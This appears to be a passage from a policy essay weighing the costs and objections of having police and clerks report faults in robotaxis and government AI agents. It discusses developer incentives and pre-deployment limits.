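A police chief might reasonably object that officers have more important work than filling in forms about robotaxis. If a driverless car is safer than the human driver it replaces, an officer could do more good by spending an hour stopping drunk drivers than by spending it reporting the car. The experiment in Gujarat supports part of this objection, since extra inspections of the wrong plants achieved very little.

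Reporting need not take much police time. If an officer spends 15 minutes on each notice, 200 notices a month take 50 hours across California. In the earlier invented example, the DMV needed 600 hours to handle the same notices. Most of the work is therefore in reading and investigating reports, and a state that won't fund that work should not ask officers to write them.

Clerks can reasonably object that in some offices the queue is already growing, and that looking for AI errors would delay people who have done nothing wrong. It seems hard to justify asking clerks to do more than report a short list of serious faults when they come across them in their normal work. An office that can't manage even that would do better to spend the money for field reporting on automatic checks.

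Companies can fairly complain that reporting burdens useful technology. Officers overlook many small offences by human drivers, so a company whose cars received a notice for every such offence would look worse than the drivers it competes with. Restrictions on the cars also affect passengers, including some who can't drive, and suspicion of software agents affects disabled applicants who rely on them. These are good arguments against penalizing companies automatically after a certain number of notices, but weaker arguments against the notices themselves, which a company can forward with little effort.

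### Letting the public do the testing

The opposite complaint is that companies have to do too little under field reporting. A developer that releases an unfinished agent can leave police officers and clerks to find its faults at public expense. In the invented fleet example, the cars committed about 700 violations before the first report, and other road users bore the risk.

Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that reviewing the results of government AI systems addresses effects rather than causes, because many bad results come from systems that work exactly as their designers intended. Officials often review a system's results, but by then its designers have already decided what it should aim for and which trade-offs it should make. Santoro wants governments to set limits before deployment, such as which goals a system may pursue and when it must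 stop and wait for a person, and to make companies demonstrate those limits before they win a contract.

This is a convincing reason not to let field reporting replace controls on design, but a less convincing reason to do without reports. Designers can't foresee every consequence of the limits they set, so somebody has to tell them when a limit isn't working. Santoro accepts that oversight still has a place once such limits exist.

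Field reporting could make things worse if it encouraged developers to test less. Suppose a developer that used to miss 20% of faults tests less carefully because officials are watching, and now misses 30%. If officials catch half of those, 15% remain instead of 10%. If the developer misses 40%, then 20% remain, as many as careful testing would leave without field reporting.

A regulator can discourage developers from being careless. It could charge them for the time that public staff spend on confirmed faults, and refuse to accept a promise to monitor reports as a substitute for testing. Each time an official finds a serious fault before the developer does, the regulator could also require the developer to explain why its tests missed the fault and what test it has added since.
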